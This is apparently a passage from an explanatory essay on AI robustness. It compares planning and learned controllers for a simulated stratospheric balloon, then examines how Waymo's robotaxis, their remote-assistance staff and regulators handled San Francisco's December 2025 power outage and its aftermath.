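The planner kept the balloon in range for about 1.8 more hours a day. It needed over a hundred times as much computation, but that matters little for a balloon that acts every three minutes.

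Pasetsky and colleagues then made the forecasts less reliable. In their simulator, the real wind W is the forecast W₀ plus an error b, and they multiplied that error by a factor μ:

W = W₀ + μb

The planner's advantage shrank as forecast errors grew. The learned controller matched it at about three times the usual error and did better beyond that, because the planner was fitting its plans too closely to inaccurate forecasts. The learned controller's better performance far from normal conditions runs against the general claim about model-free agents. But the test used only 100 flights at each level of error, and neither system was designed to detect that forecasts had become unreliable. A planner that detected this change could, for example, rely less on distant predictions.

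Correcting the forecast also helped the planner more than any other improvement Pasetsky and colleagues tested. The planner did better with a single column of corrected winds than with the full, uncorrected forecast, which covered other places and future times. It outperformed the learned controller even with a greatly simplified model of the balloon. For this task, a current estimate of the wind seems to matter more than an exact model of the balloon's physics.

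The comparison does not explain why the learned controller did worse in normal conditions. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that its network might be unable to represent the best strategy or might have needed more training. They also ran no real flights, so the planner remains untested against the differences between the simulator and the stratosphere.

### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the lights with hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them.

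Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars already treated an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sends a request for a person at the company to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, so many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

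At a later City Hall hearing, Waymo said that about 70 people were available at any time to help its fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The fleet then had more than 2,500 cars. Suppose each request takes one minute to answer. Seventy people can handle 70 requests a minute, so if 100 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request waits more than four minutes. The arrangement works well when cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut affects many of them at once. HYDRA has the same weakness because it assumes a single novelty.

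The fixed-world assumption therefore failed partly in Waymo's support system. The cars had a rule for one dark signal, but the company had too few people to handle requests about thousands of them. CBS News also reports that cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed, which Waymo's statement doesn't mention. Both problems may have contributed, but they need different remedies, because extra staff can't help a car without a connection.

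People, rather than Waymo's cars, did most of the adapting during San Francisco's power outages. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) describes how Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive the locations of stranded cars, one of which was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m., had the cars park, and brought them back to its depots in stages. It resumed service the next day.

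The cars' overall performance is hard to judge. CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, which is few compared with 7,000 successful crossings. But the 7,000 figure comes from Waymo, some stoppages may have gone unreported, and a single car can block a whole street. Waymo also doesn't say what share of crossings needed human confirmation, so it is unclear how much the cars did by themselves. Human drivers were stuck too, and nobody measured how a similar number of ordinary taxis would have done.

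The cars combine detailed maps, live sensor readings, rules for dark traffic signals and human advice, so the stoppages can't be traced to any one training method and don't test model-free learning.

### Correction by the developers

Waymo responded with a software update that gives every car in its fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. The cars had detected the dark signals, but people worked out that the scale of the outage was the important change, and developers changed the cars' behaviour. Holder and colleagues don't count such corrections as open-world AI, but the corrections can work well in practice because one update reaches every car, including those that never encountered the problem, and engineers can test it before release.

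Its main weakness is the delay before the update arrives, when people have to keep the system safe. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, said less human intervention would make the cars safer. He said they could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but regulators had required one. The two proposals address different failures, since more remote staff would help with a backlog, but a car that has lost its connection needs a safe way to act alone.

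Developers also tend to correct the problem they have just seen. Earlier in December 2025, Waymo had issued a software recall because some cars illegally passed stopped school buses (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). In July 2026, Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock in San Francisco, during the Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A holiday crowd presents different problems from a power cut, so the July gridlock doesn't show that the December update failed.

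In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Construction zones are common, so the cars may not have met anything outside their training. But the order covered all of the state's freeways, a much broader response than a software update to how the cars handle construction zones.
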